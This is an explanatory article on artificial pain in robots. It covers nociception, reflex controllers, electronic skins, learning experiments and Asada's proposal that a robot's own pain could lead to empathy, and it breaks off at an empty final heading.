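# Artificial pain in robots, for self-protection and for empathy

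## What artificial pain is and why roboticists want it

Artificial pain is a signal in a robot that indicates actual or threatened damage and changes what the robot does next. In a typical design, sensors on a robot arm measure how hard something presses on it, software converts the measurement into a level of pain, and that level determines whether the arm continues, backs away or stops its task. The term does not imply that the robot feels anything.

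Roboticists have pursued artificial pain for two purposes, self-protection and empathy. *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2016) describes a controller that makes a robot arm pull back from contact that could damage it. In 2019, the roboticist Minoru Asada argued that a robot with pain of its own might come to respond to the pain of others.

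### Nociception and felt pain

Nociception is the detection and signalling of stimuli that could cause damage, whether or not anyone feels anything. In animals, sensory neurons called nociceptors respond to intense pressure, heat or chemicals and send electrical signals to the spinal cord. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), by contrast, defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles an experience that does. In the notes to its 2020 revision of the definition, the IASP adds that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain.

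Pain and nociception can each occur without the other. Van Strien and Hollmann (2025), in *Pain Perception and Modulation*, give the example of phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb that no longer exists and so has no nociceptors. Nociception can also occur without pain. It often makes people shift their posture, without noticing, before a joint or a patch of skin is harmed. Van Strien and Hollmann summarize nociception as an input to the brain and pain as an output.

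Felt pain has two components. The sensory component covers where the pain is, how strong it is and what it is like (burning, stabbing, dull). The affective component is the unpleasantness, together with the urge to make it stop. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* points out that people in pain do not usually separate the two. The brain does to some extent, with the somatosensory cortices dealing mainly with the sensory component and the anterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula mainly with the affective one. Van Strien and Hollmann warn that this division oversimplifies a heavily interconnected network. It is still useful for robots, because a pressure sensor can easily supply location and strength but not unpleasantness.

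The withdrawal reflex, a fast automatic movement away from a damaging stimulus, needs very little of this machinery. Sensory fibres from the skin connect to neurons in the spinal cord that trigger a coordinated pull of the limb's muscles before the brain has finished processing the signal. Someone who touches a hot stove has typically moved the arm before feeling the pain, according to the IU Pressbooks textbook chapter *Reflexes*. The brain can still strengthen or weaken the reflex, according to *Modulation of the nociceptive withdrawal reflex in walking*, and expectation affects it too. In a 2021 interview, TUM's *Why robots need reflexes*, Kuehn described an experiment in which volunteers had to pull a hand back from a slap without hitting an obstacle behind the elbow. They withdrew differently when they knew that hitting the obstacle would also hurt.

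Kuehn and Haddadin separate the emotional experience of pain from the nociceptive signals that may lead to it, and state that they model only the signals. Their title uses the phrase "feel pain", but in the text they put "feels" in quotation marks and define robot pain as an interpretation of simulated nerve signals in context. In the TUM interview, Haddadin said that robots are tools and that artificial pain is "nothing more than a technical signal". The claim was no broader a decade after the original paper. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), a study of a skin-covered robot arm, uses the term artificial nociception and explicitly sets subjective pain aside.

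### What the signal is for

Kuehn and Haddadin's initial complaint was that research on physical contact between people and robots had done a great deal for human safety, enough to shape international standards, but rather little for the safety of the robot. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, illustrated the gap with an earlier reflex controller that steered an arm away from people and protected the arm only as a by-product. A robot that protects itself has to detect an unexpected disturbance, assess the damage it might do, and choose a countermeasure.

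Kuehn also told Ackerman that protecting the robot protects the people around it, since undetected damage can cause accidents when robots and workers share a space. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) gives the example of a collision that leaves a robot's shell rough or sharp, which a lasting pain signal could flag. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result. A pain reflex could also endanger people, because an arm that jerks away from one person may hit another. A robot would have to pull back without hitting anything else, as the volunteers did when they kept their elbows clear of the obstacle.

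The remaining reason is learning. Pain teaches an animal what to avoid next time, and it might do the same for a machine.

The standard biological evidence for all of this comes from people who cannot feel pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) reports on six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain anywhere in the body. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in the first four years of life, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections that were discovered only later, because the child had a painless limp or had stopped using a limb. Two had been scalded without feeling pain. A boy from outside these families had first drawn the researchers' attention. He had performed in the street by putting knives through his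 arms and walking on burning coals, and he died just before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

More cases are available for a related disorder in which patients also cannot sweat. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain*, combined their own three cases with 178 from the literature. Of these 181 patients, 75% injured themselves (by biting their tongue or fingers, for example), 64% had fractures or deformed joints, and 24% had recurrent infections. The inability to feel pain may not explain all of this harm. Three quarters of the patients also had an intellectual disability, which could itself raise the risk of injury, and some of the infections may reflect weaker immunity to one common bacterium, a problem that GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* describes. But the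 six children in Pakistan were badly hurt even though their parents, teachers and doctors described them as having normal intelligence.

The children could feel touch, pressure and the position of their limbs, and could tell hot food from cold. When a doctor squeezed the Achilles tendon, they felt the squeeze but did not mind it. They were like a robot with working contact sensors but no signal to distinguish harmful contact from harmless contact. The older children had learned which events should hurt, well enough to act injured after a football tackle, but this knowledge did not make up for the missing signal.

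The children's injuries, however, cannot show whether nociception or the feeling of pain protects the body, because the children had probably lost both. Their mutations disable a sodium channel in the nociceptors, where nociception begins. An engineer who copies only nociception is assuming that the signal protects well enough without the feeling. That assumption seems reasonable for the withdrawal reflex, since the arm moves before the pain registers, but it is much less obvious for learning.

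### Can a pain-like signal teach a robot?

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tested the learning claim in an experiment that combined nociceptive signals with punishment. They had noticed that roboticists used nociceptive signals almost entirely to trigger preprogrammed movements, while the punishments used in machine learning were usually arbitrary numbers unconnected to the robot's body.

A simulated arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, had to bring its hand within 10 mm of a target, moving only at the shoulder and elbow. The learning program had no model of the arm and had to find the right movements by trial and error. "Nociception" here meant closeness to a joint's limits. A joint began to signal when it entered the top or bottom tenth of its range, and the signal peaked at the mechanical stop. Nothing struck the arm, and the potential damage that the researchers report is this signal added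 up over time.

The program learned by reinforcement, which means that it strengthened actions that turned out better than it expected. The size of the surprise at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $s_t$ is the state the arm is in, $V$ is the program's current estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, and $\gamma$ discounts rewards that lie further off. A pain-like signal can enter this equation in two places. As punishment, it makes $r_t$ smaller whenever a joint nears its limit. As nociceptive input, it leaves the reward alone and becomes part of $s_t$, one more thing the program can perceive.

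The researchers compared four versions: reward only, reward with punishment, reward with nociceptive input, and reward with both. They tuned each version separately, then trained its best networks from ten random starting points, with 20 passes through 1,000 practice reaches. These are the main results from Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, with $p$ below 0.05 as the usual threshold for calling a difference significant:

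| Measure | Punishment, against reward only | Nociceptive input, against reward only | Nociceptive input, against punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning error | 7% lower (p = 0.96) | 31% lower (p = 0.15) | 26% lower (p = 0.37) |
| Error summed over training (lower means faster learning) | 44% higher (p < 0.001) | 1% lower (p = 0.996) | 32% lower (p < 0.001) |
| Potential damage during learning | 50% higher (p < 0.001) | 3% lower (p = 0.90) | 35% lower (p < 0.001) |
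| Potential damage after learning | 23% higher (p = 0.44) | 22% lower (p = 0.49) | 36% lower (p = 0.02) |
| Steps per reach after learning | 3% more (p = 0.20) | 3% fewer (p = 0.11) | 6% fewer (p < 0.001) |

Punishing a robot arm by reducing its reward when it strained its joints made it strain them about 50% more during learning than an arm trained with reward only, and it also learned more slowly. Adding nociceptive input helped somewhat, but the punished arm's potential damage during learning was still 27% higher than with reward only.

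Nociceptive input did clearly better than punishment on every measure except positioning error. The evidence that it improves on reward alone is much weaker. The 31% cut in error, the study's most striking figure, was not statistically significant. The only reliable gain over reward alone was a 1.5% drop in the number of steps taken during learning. The researchers conclude that nociception can improve both learning and behaviour, but their results support a narrower claim that if a designer uses a pain-like signal in a task like this, it works better as information than as a penalty.

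Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that punishment impaired learning because adding reward and punishment into a single number destroys information. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10 with no punishment. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the best networks trained with punishment used a reward of 10 and a maximum punishment of 0.1, and such totals are easy to tell apart. The result may not be general either. They cite an earlier reaching study by Tamosiunaite and colleagues in which punishment at the joint limits sped up learning. That study also rewarded the arm for getting closer to the target, not only for reaching it.

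Another limitation of the experiment is that the nociceptive signal gave the program no new information. The signal is calculated from the angle of each joint, which the program already received, so it only made part of that information more prominent. Pain in an animal provides information the animal could not otherwise have, such as that a particular surface burns. A fair test of whether pain helps a robot learn would need a robot that encounters such unexpected hazards and can remember them.

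### Would an emergency stop do?

A sceptical engineer might still doubt that a robot needs anything like pain. A collision detector that halts the robot when it senses an unexpected force protects both the robot and whoever it touched, and has far fewer parameters to tune. Sometimes an even simpler measure is enough. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026), a study of simulated agents whose bodies wear out, reports that an agent does not need the protection from its model of its own body when a work rule already caps its exposure to strain.

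Haddadin accepts part of the objection. Most robots, he told TUM, "just stop" and wait for a person to act. That makes sense in some situations, but a robot that stops on a hot stove keeps burning. More generally, stopping treats every contact alike, whereas a graded response lets the robot keep working. In Kuehn and Haddadin's system, a harmless bump counts as no pain, and the arm compensates for the push and continues its task. In light or moderate pain, it retreats and then returns, moving away faster and further if the pain is moderate. Only severe pain ends the task. The skin-covered arm of 2026 also returns to its position and resumes. Telling contacts apart also matters for delicate work. Łysoń (2026), in *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć*, describes a robot hand from China whose artificial skin makes it recoil from a needle but lets it grip a pencil lead half a millimetre thick.

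This is a good answer for a robot that people brush against all day, but it supports only grading the response, which an engineer could do with force thresholds and no mention of pain. The answer is also weaker for severe pain, when Kuehn and Haddadin's arm goes limp, holding up only its own weight, and cannot resume its task until a person intervenes. That is close to what an emergency stop already does. Kuehn and Haddadin also did not test their controller against a plain stop to measure the damage avoided or the working time saved.

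## How a damaging contact becomes a protective movement

Early robot reflexes mostly tied a single force sensor to a preset movement. Kuehn and Haddadin put several stages between the contact and the movement, and they call the whole chain an artificial robot nervous system. A simulated skin calculates how many artificial neurons a contact activates. Software then sorts the contact into one of four pain classes (none, light, moderate or severe), and a controller changes how the arm moves.

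### From contact to pain class

The skin is a purely mathematical model. It is 20 mm thick, with layers of 2, 4 and 14 mm that roughly follow the proportions of human skin. The top layer has ten artificial neurons per cubic centimetre, and the deeper layers have 5% and 10% more.

Each neuron stays idle until something stimulates it, fires a pulse of fixed size, and then rests. Firing and resting each last one time step, so a neuron under steady pressure fires every second step, however hard the pressure is. A human nociceptor fires faster as the stimulus grows, whereas a stronger contact on the simulated skin activates more neurons.

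The number of active neurons in a layer is the density $\rho$ multiplied by the volume of tissue that the contact disturbs:

$$N = \rho V, \qquad V = \pi\,\Delta\delta\,(2r_c\,\Delta\delta - \Delta\delta^2)$$

$\Delta\delta$ is how far the object has sunk into the layer, and $r_c$ is the object's radius. The formula treats the disturbed tissue as a cylinder, and the part in brackets is the square of the cylinder's radius. Suppose an object with a radius of 0.1 m makes a dent 1 mm deep. The disturbed volume is $\pi \times 0.001 \times (0.0002 - 0.000001)$, or about $6.3 \times 10^{-7}$ cubic metres, and contains about 6 neurons. A 2 mm dent activates about 25 neurons. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the count because the dent becomes wider as well as deeper.

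Kuehn and Haddadin intended the number of active neurons to climb faster once an object reaches a deeper layer. But the equation as printed measures depth from zero again in each layer, so the third millimetre adds only about 7 neurons, while the second adds 19. The equation also gives very low counts for small objects, although a small hard object can easily do more damage than a broad one. A large marble with a radius of 1 cm, pressed 1 mm deep, activates less than one neuron on average.

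From such counts the system derives four signals, each with its own effect on the arm:

| Signal | How the simulated skin calculates it | Effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, $p(\sigma)$ | Neurons down to about twice the depth of the dent, because pressure reaches below it | Moves the target position away from the contact |
| Repetition, $\xi$ | A tally that grows while an object pushes in and decays once it withdraws | Raises the stiffness |
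| Depth, $r(\delta)$ | Neurons within the dent | Adds torque |
| Speed, $r_v$ | How fast the depth count is changing | Adds torque |

The simulation calculates all four signals from the same information: the object's size, the depth of the dent and how that depth changes over time. Even "stress" is a second count based on depth. The signals would carry separate information only in a robot with a separate sensor for each.

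Kuehn and Haddadin divide the pain classes with three thresholds. They define thresholds for all four signals but use only the stress signal to decide when the arm moves to the next class. An arm in moderate pain cannot drop back to light pain. It has to recover completely first, which keeps it from switching back and forth between two reactions when the pressure hovers near a threshold.

### From pain class to movement

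The controller uses impedance control, which makes an arm yield to outside forces as if a spring and a damper connected each joint to its target angle. The further someone pushes the arm from its target, the harder it pushes back, and the damper keeps it from bouncing. A stiff position controller, by contrast, gives way very little. Kuehn and Haddadin calculate the torque (turning force) that the motors should produce as

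$$\tau_d = K_d(s)\,(q_d(s) - q) + D(q)\,\dot{q} + \tau_{ff}(s) + \tau_G(q)$$

- $\tau_d$ is the desired torque at each joint.
- $s$ is the list of four signals from the skin.
- $q$ is the list of current joint angles, and $\dot{q}$ is how fast they are changing.
- $q_d(s)$ is the list of target angles.
- $K_d(s)$ is the stiffness of the imaginary springs.
- $D(q)$ is the strength of the dampers, which depends on the arm's posture.
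- $\tau_{ff}(s)$ is feedforward torque, an extra push that the controller adds directly.
- $\tau_G(q)$ is the torque that holds up the arm's own weight.

The plus sign before $D(q)\,\dot{q}$ is probably a misprint, because a damping term has to oppose motion and a plus sign would make this one accelerate the motion.

Pain affects the arm's movement through the three terms that depend on $s$. Without pain, the target and stiffness keep their normal values. If a harmless push holds the arm out of place, a correcting torque builds up until the arm returns.

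In light or moderate pain, the stress signal sets how fast the target moves away from the contact, so a long press moves it further than a tap of the same strength. The springs pull the arm after the target. Repeated contacts stiffen the springs, which makes the arm follow faster, and deep or fast contacts add a direct push. Once the contact ends, these changes fade, more slowly after moderate pain than after light pain. The controller needs the location and direction of the contact for all of these responses, and Kuehn and Haddadin assume that other sensors supply them.

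Stiffening the arm speeds up its retreat, but it could also make a second collision worse, because a stiffer arm gives way less to anything it hits.

When the pain is severe, the arm goes limp because the controller drops the springs and the added push, keeping only the damping and the torque that supports the arm's weight.

### What the tests established

Kuehn and Haddadin first simulated straight-line collisions in which an object moving at 0.5 m/s hit a robot. The robot and the object each weighed 4.5 kg. The robot had to hold its position with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, so a displacement of 1 cm produced a restoring force of 50 newtons.

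They then varied the gains, which set how strongly a signal changes the controller. A larger gain moved the target further or stiffened the spring faster, up to 5,500 newtons per metre. Depth and speed could each add at most 50 newtons of push. The simulations confirmed that an engineer can tune the three responses separately, but they recorded the controller's settings, not damage to the robot.

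For the physical test, the researchers fitted a seven-joint KUKA arm with one BioTac, a fingertip-shaped sensor that measures pressure, vibration and temperature. A person pressed the sensor with a finger. The arm produced the reaction designed for light, moderate or severe pain, depending on how hard the person pressed.

The researchers also added a heat reflex, which moved every joint by 5 degrees, after which the arm paused for four seconds before returning. When they touched the sensor with a plastic cup of near-boiling water, too lightly to trigger the pressure reflex, the arm withdrew.

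These physical tests did not use the simulated neurons. The BioTac's pressure reading replaced the stress signal, and a simple counter replaced the repetition signal. Nothing replaced the depth and speed signals, and the published settings include no gains for the torque those signals would have added. The researchers chose the target-position gains and the size of the heat reflex by trial and error, and based the stiffness settings on the KUKA arm's specifications.

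The experiment therefore shows that a pain class can be used to select a suitable reaction on a real robot arm when the settings are tuned to that arm and the touches tested. It provides no evidence that the artificial neurons work better than an ordinary pressure reading, and it includes no conventional reflex for comparison.

Later researchers developed different parts of the chain. Wang, Guadarrama Olvera and Cheng (2025) modelled the anatomy of the heat reflex more closely. In their model, temperature sensors in a robot's skin send signals to simulated sensory neurons, which act on a motor neuron through an interneuron (a connecting neuron in the spinal cord). Haddadin worked with Vorndamme and Figueredo on how a robot chooses its reaction. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* describes their reflex engine, which overrides the robot's normal movement during a collision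 and selects a manoeuvre that preserves, relaxes or abandons the task.

### Electronic skins that trigger a reflex

Other groups have built physical skins, often with circuits in the skin itself that trigger withdrawal. Sending every reading to a central computer instead takes wiring and time, and a fault in that computer can disable the whole system.

*Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* described a design in 2020 whose sensing nodes link touch with pain signals and trigger a robot arm's escape reflex. The nodes use memtransistors, components that combine switching with memory. A University of Glasgow team built an electronic skin that learns its responses without relying on a central processor. In the university's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots*, a member of the team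 called pain "a shorthand way to explain the process of learning from external stimulus".

In December 2025, Yuyu Gao, Xinge Yu and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on an electronic skin that has a pain reflex and can detect its own injuries. Pressure sensors in a stretchable polymer feed a circuit that produces voltage pulses. According to the technology site TechSpot, harder pressure makes the pulses more frequent, as in a human nerve, and their shape, size and duration identify the sensor. Many sensors can therefore share one channel. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a 2025 doctoral thesis that Yu supervised, gives the skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a one-gram object.

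Ordinary touch signals go to the robot's central computer, but when the pressure is too high, the skin sends a pulse directly to the motors, as The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings* explains. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) adds that persistent pressure can also trigger the reflex. In tests, a robot arm wearing the skin recoiled from excessive pressure. The team set the pain threshold by comparing the sensor readings with pressures that people find painful. This may make the robot's reactions easier for people to understand, but to protect itself, a robot needs a threshold based on what would damage it.

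The skin detects injuries by monitoring a regular pulse that each sensor sends even when nothing touches it. If the pulses stop, the system marks that area as damaged or disconnected, and someone can then replace the affected tile, which attaches with magnets. According to The Debrief, the pulses are 75 to 150 seconds apart, so a robot might keep working for a minute or more after a cut before the system registers it. The skin also detects only pressure, not heat or chemicals, and can misread contact at several points at once.

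The robot hand that recoils from a needle is stronger evidence that a reflex prevents damage. Łysoń describes its skin, developed at China's Southern University of Science and Technology and partner institutions, as a soft gel with flexible electrodes and more than 10,000 sensing points. Each point has its own signal frequency, so the system can read many points at once. It produces a new map of touch every 10 milliseconds and takes about 23 milliseconds to go from measurement to interpretation.

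The system classifies a contact as dangerous based on the force, how concentrated it is, and how quickly the pattern of pressure changes. A needle can therefore count as dangerous even when it presses lightly, which Kuehn and Haddadin's simulated skin would miss. The hand loosened its grip on a spiny chestnut and drew back from a needle before the point pierced the hand's surface. When the researchers turned off the protective reaction, the hand kept moving and some of its sensors were ruined.

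This comparison shows that reacting is better than carrying on, but not that withdrawal is better than an emergency stop, since a hand that stopped at the same warning might also have escaped damage. Łysoń also cautions that an oversensitive skin could keep interrupting work on rough objects, and that the demonstrations do not establish reliability in everyday use.

### Which way should the arm move?

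After a robot detects a harmful contact, it has to choose which way to withdraw. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Laura Babayeva, Lukas Rustler and Matej Hoffmann of the Czech Technical University in Prague compared three ways of withdrawing, using a six-joint industrial arm with ten pressure pads over its surface. Each pad sends a single pressure value about 25 times a second, so the robot can tell which pad someone touched but not where on the pad.

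The software converts the rise in pressure, $p$, into a pain gain $G$ between 0 (no withdrawal) and 1 (full withdrawal). It measures $p$ in hectopascals (hPa), and one hectopascal is about the pressure under a centimetre of water:

$$G(p)=\begin{cases}0, & p<6\\ 0.35\,S\!\left(\frac{p-6}{6}\right), & 6\le p<12\\ 0.35+0.65\,S\!\left(\frac{p-12}{8}\right), & 12\le p<20\\ 1, & p\ge 20\end{cases}$$

The function $S$ rises from 0 to 1 along a gentle S-shaped curve:

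$$S(x)=\frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(0)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(0)}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3(x-0.5)}}$$

For example, a rise of 9 hPa gives a gain of 0.175, and a rise of 16 hPa gives 0.675. The value 0.35 comes from an earlier experiment on human reflexes by Serrao and colleagues. Volunteers bent their elbows by about 2.3 degrees when a stimulus was three times their pain threshold and by 6.5 degrees when it was four times the threshold, a ratio of about 0.35. The Prague researchers chose the pressure thresholds by trial for their own robot and skin, not from biological data.

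They tested these reflexes:

- **Uniform:** Any touch above 6 hPa moves the first four joints by the same amounts (20, 35, 73 and 36.5 degrees), wherever and however hard the person presses.
- **Location-dependent:** The arm imitates human withdrawal, with joint movements that depend on the pain gain and on the part of the arm that the person touches. A full-strength reaction to a touch on the wrist turns the shoulder by 42 degrees, the elbow by about 117 and the wrist by 73.
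- **Cartesian:** The touched pad moves directly away from the contact for half a second, at a speed proportional to the pain gain.

Fifteen people tried all three reflexes in a game in which they touched whichever pad turned red, at least ten times for each reflex. The uniform reflex got seven more votes than its nearest rival for feeling safest. It also came first for seeming natural and human-like, but only by one or two votes. The Cartesian reflex came first by one vote as the most appropriate reaction to touch. The location-dependent reflex, which is the closest to human biology, did not come first on any measure.

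The researchers suggest that people preferred the uniform reflex because they could predict it after a few touches, and the participants' comments support this. Despite the vote, the three reflexes scored almost the same on a separate questionnaire scale for perceived safety, so the evidence about safety is mixed.

A reflex can also feel safe without being safe. The uniform and location-dependent reflexes fold the arm towards its base whatever the direction of the contact, so in some postures they can move the touched pad towards the person. The Cartesian reflex always moves the pad away. Participants mainly disliked its abruptness, which the researchers think a longer, smoother movement could reduce.

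## Whether a robot's own pain could lead to empathy

Kuehn and Haddadin's reflexes protect only the robot that has them. Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind*, noted that they had not considered empathy, and proposed that a robot's own pain could be its starting point. His hypothesis has five steps:

1. Engineers build a pain nervous system into a robot so that it can feel pain.
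2. The robot develops a mirror neuron system, through which it may feel pain in others.
3. Several forms of empathy develop, from simply catching another's emotion to compassion.
4. A proto-morality, or rudimentary morality, emerges.
5. The robot becomes a moral agent, which can treat others morally and is owed moral consideration in return.

Mirror neurons are brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Asada assumes they also let one individual share another's pain.

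Asada is less sure of the later steps than of the earlier ones. *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind* (Asada, 2023), a talk abstract, still listed the pain system as something to build, but rephrased the steps about mirror neurons, empathy and moral agency as questions. He numbered the items in order of his confidence and put a legal system for robots last.

### Asada's two-stage design

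In the first stage, the robot learns about its own pain. Ordinary touch signals go to a module based on the somatosensory cortex, which registers the location and strength of the contact. Pain signals go there and also to modules based on the amygdala, the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which set the robot's emotional state. The robot stores images of the situations in which it was hurt. It also learns actions that reduce the pain signal, such as pulling away or rubbing the spot. Rubbing helps because the design copies the gate theory of pain, which holds that ordinary touch signals can partly block pain signals in the spinal cord.

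The second stage adds the mirror neuron system. When the robot sees someone else in a painful situation, this system activates the same emotional modules, and the robot recalls a similar experience of its own. It then learns actions that reduce the other's pain. Asada cites a brain-imaging study by Singer and colleagues in which people saw their loved ones in painful situations. Empathy involved only the brain regions linked to the affective component of pain (its unpleasantness), not those linked to its location and strength.

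The hypothesis therefore depends on the affective component, which Asada had not built. He had a soft touch sensor, a small cylinder of silicone rubber containing a disk of iron particles above four flat coils. Pressing the rubber moves the disk, which changes the electrical behaviour of the coils, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. The sensor could easily distinguish a hammer blow from a rubbing finger because the blow produced a sharper waveform, but it had no mechanism to make the blow unpleasant.

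In February 2020, Asada told a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that his group had connected touch sensors to Affetto, a realistic child-like robot head that can change its facial expression. People can recognize a wince as a sign of pain, but making one does not help the robot tell when a person is in pain.

Asada drew on earlier models for the mirror neuron system. In one by Nagai and colleagues, a robot with blurry, infant-like vision cannot tell its own movements from other people's, so it connects both to its own motor commands. These connections remain when its vision sharpens, so seeing someone else move then activates the robot's motor system. Asada suggested that such mirroring could extend from actions to emotions. He pointed to a model by Watanabe and colleagues in which a simulated infant starts with only pleasure and displeasure, and acquires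 happiness, surprise and anger by interacting with a caregiver.

He acknowledged that much was missing and called the generation of moral behaviour "a story of fantasy". He also listed three unsolved technical problems, which make up most of the design: connecting the sensory component of pain to the affective one, recalling a past experience when someone else is in pain, and choosing an action that helps.

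### A robot that remembers what hurt it

In *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, Feng and Zeng (2022) built part of the first stage on a real Nao, the small humanoid whose arm Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues had simulated. Their system infers injury from a mismatch between what the robot predicts about its arm and what it senses, without using a pain sensor.

The robot first moved its straight left arm at random and learned where its hand appeared in the camera image for each set of shoulder and wrist angles. From then on, it could predict what it should see. Feng and Zeng express the total mismatch as

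$$F = [s_v - g_v(\hat\phi)]^2 + [s_p - g_p(\hat\phi)]^2 + [\hat\phi - g_\phi(\phi', a')]^2$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the robot's estimate of its arm's current state. The first term compares the hand's position in the image, $s_v$, with the position that this estimate predicts, and the second does the same for the measured joint angles, $s_p$. The third compares the estimate with what should have followed from the arm's previous state, $\phi'$, and the last command, $a'$. When everything matches, $F$ is zero. Any mismatch activates a group of simulated pain neurons.

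To avoid damaging the robot, the researchers staged two injuries. In one, they bent its elbow with a black object. The software ignored the elbow sensor and treated the arm as a single rigid piece, so the bend resembled a fracture. The hand appeared in the wrong place, the pain neurons fired, and the robot said "OUCH!" In the other, a blow from the object made the program stop carrying out movement commands. The hand stayed still when the robot expected it to move, and the pain neurons and the "OUCH!" were triggered again.

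The black object was in the camera's view during both staged injuries. Because the network strengthens a connection when one neuron fires just before another, it linked the sight of the object to the pain neurons. When the object approached again, the pain neurons fired before anything had touched the robot, and the robot moved to avoid the object.

Feng and Zeng's robot learned something that it could not have worked out from its joint angles alone, which was not possible in Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment. It also remembered the sight of what had hurt it, as Asada's design requires. But it did not learn how to relieve its pain, because Feng and Zeng had programmed the avoidance movement. They acknowledge that they have not verified the system under other conditions, and they leave empathy to future work.

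Treating mismatch as pain also has drawbacks. The robot would register pain when a person gently guided its arm, even if this did no damage, and it would fail to register a burn that didn't move the arm. Because the robot makes predictions only about its own arm, it cannot detect an injury to someone else in a comparable way.

Roboticists have also looked for distress in a robot's other physical states. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) compares a low battery to hunger and hot motors to being too warm. In 2015, Lim and Okuno built a basic robot along these lines, with an artificial insula to evaluate its physical states. It developed by interacting with human caregivers who expressed praise, prohibition and comfort.

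### Agents that share each other's distress

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used simulated agents to test whether sharing distress leads to helping. Each agent has to keep its energy near a set level. Its drive, $D$, measures how badly it is doing, and it earns a reward, $r$, when the drive falls:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that scales the reward.

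The researchers compared two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means knowing another's state without being moved by it, and an agent with this kind receives information about its partner's energy. Affective empathy means that another's state changes one's own. For this kind, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

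The first task is based on Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, which shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can only wait. At each step, a well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and it stays hungry until it gets food. The run ends if either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row.

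An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when fed and 3.0 when hungry. If the Possessor's reward depends only on its own drive, eating is always its best choice, even when it knows the Partner is hungry. With the added term, a hungry Partner raises the Possessor's drive by about 1.5, and passing food removes the increase.

After training, agents with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely helped. Those with only affective empathy could not see when the Partner was hungry, so they passed food often. Those with both kinds passed it mainly when the Partner needed it.

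In this task, the simulation gave the Possessor direct access to the Partner's energy state. The researchers then made the Possessor infer that state from an "emotional expression", five numbers that each agent displays and that depend on its energy. The Possessor learned how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy, then used the same mapping to infer the Partner's energy. This "self-decoder" is a working counterpart to Asada's mirror neuron system, since the agent uses what it has learned about itself to infer another agent's state.

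They tested it in a row of five positions, with food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other. The Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across instead of eating it. Each agent lost 0.003 units of energy per step and gained 0.1 from a meal, and the run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1. Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals:

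| Possessor's empathy | Trained self-decoder | Untrained self-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Affective only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A Partner that started at the set level of 0 and received no food would last about 333 steps, so Possessors with only cognitive empathy apparently fed it little or nothing. With affective empathy, the pair survived about six times as long. The further gain from combining both kinds is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Even an untrained decoder, which read the Partner's expressions roughly at random, prolonged survival. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and say it needs further study.

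The experiment is good evidence that affective empathy can produce helping where cognitive empathy does not, but much weaker evidence that a robot's own pain leads to empathy. The agents ran short of energy and were not injured. More importantly, the researchers wrote the empathy into the equation, including its weight of 0.5. Agents with only their own distress developed no concern for their partners. Yoshida and Man conclude that self-regulating agents need an additional coupling mechanism, which Asada hoped would develop.

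The helper may not need distress of its own. Yoshida and Man did not test an agent that had no needs and earned reward only by keeping the Partner fed. Such an agent would probably help at least as reliably.

The agent's own experience matters for the self-decoder, but the decoder works because both agents express the same state in the same way. Robots and people express their states differently, so a robot that learned how its own damage signals look would still have to learn separately what a human grimace means.

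In the simulation, the Possessor could not avoid the Partner's distress, because the equation added it at every step. A physical robot that shared pain through its camera could end the unpleasantness by looking away, and the first stage of Asada's design trains it to avoid whatever hurts. His design would need something more to make the robot prefer helping to leaving.

### Do people need pain of their own to empathize?

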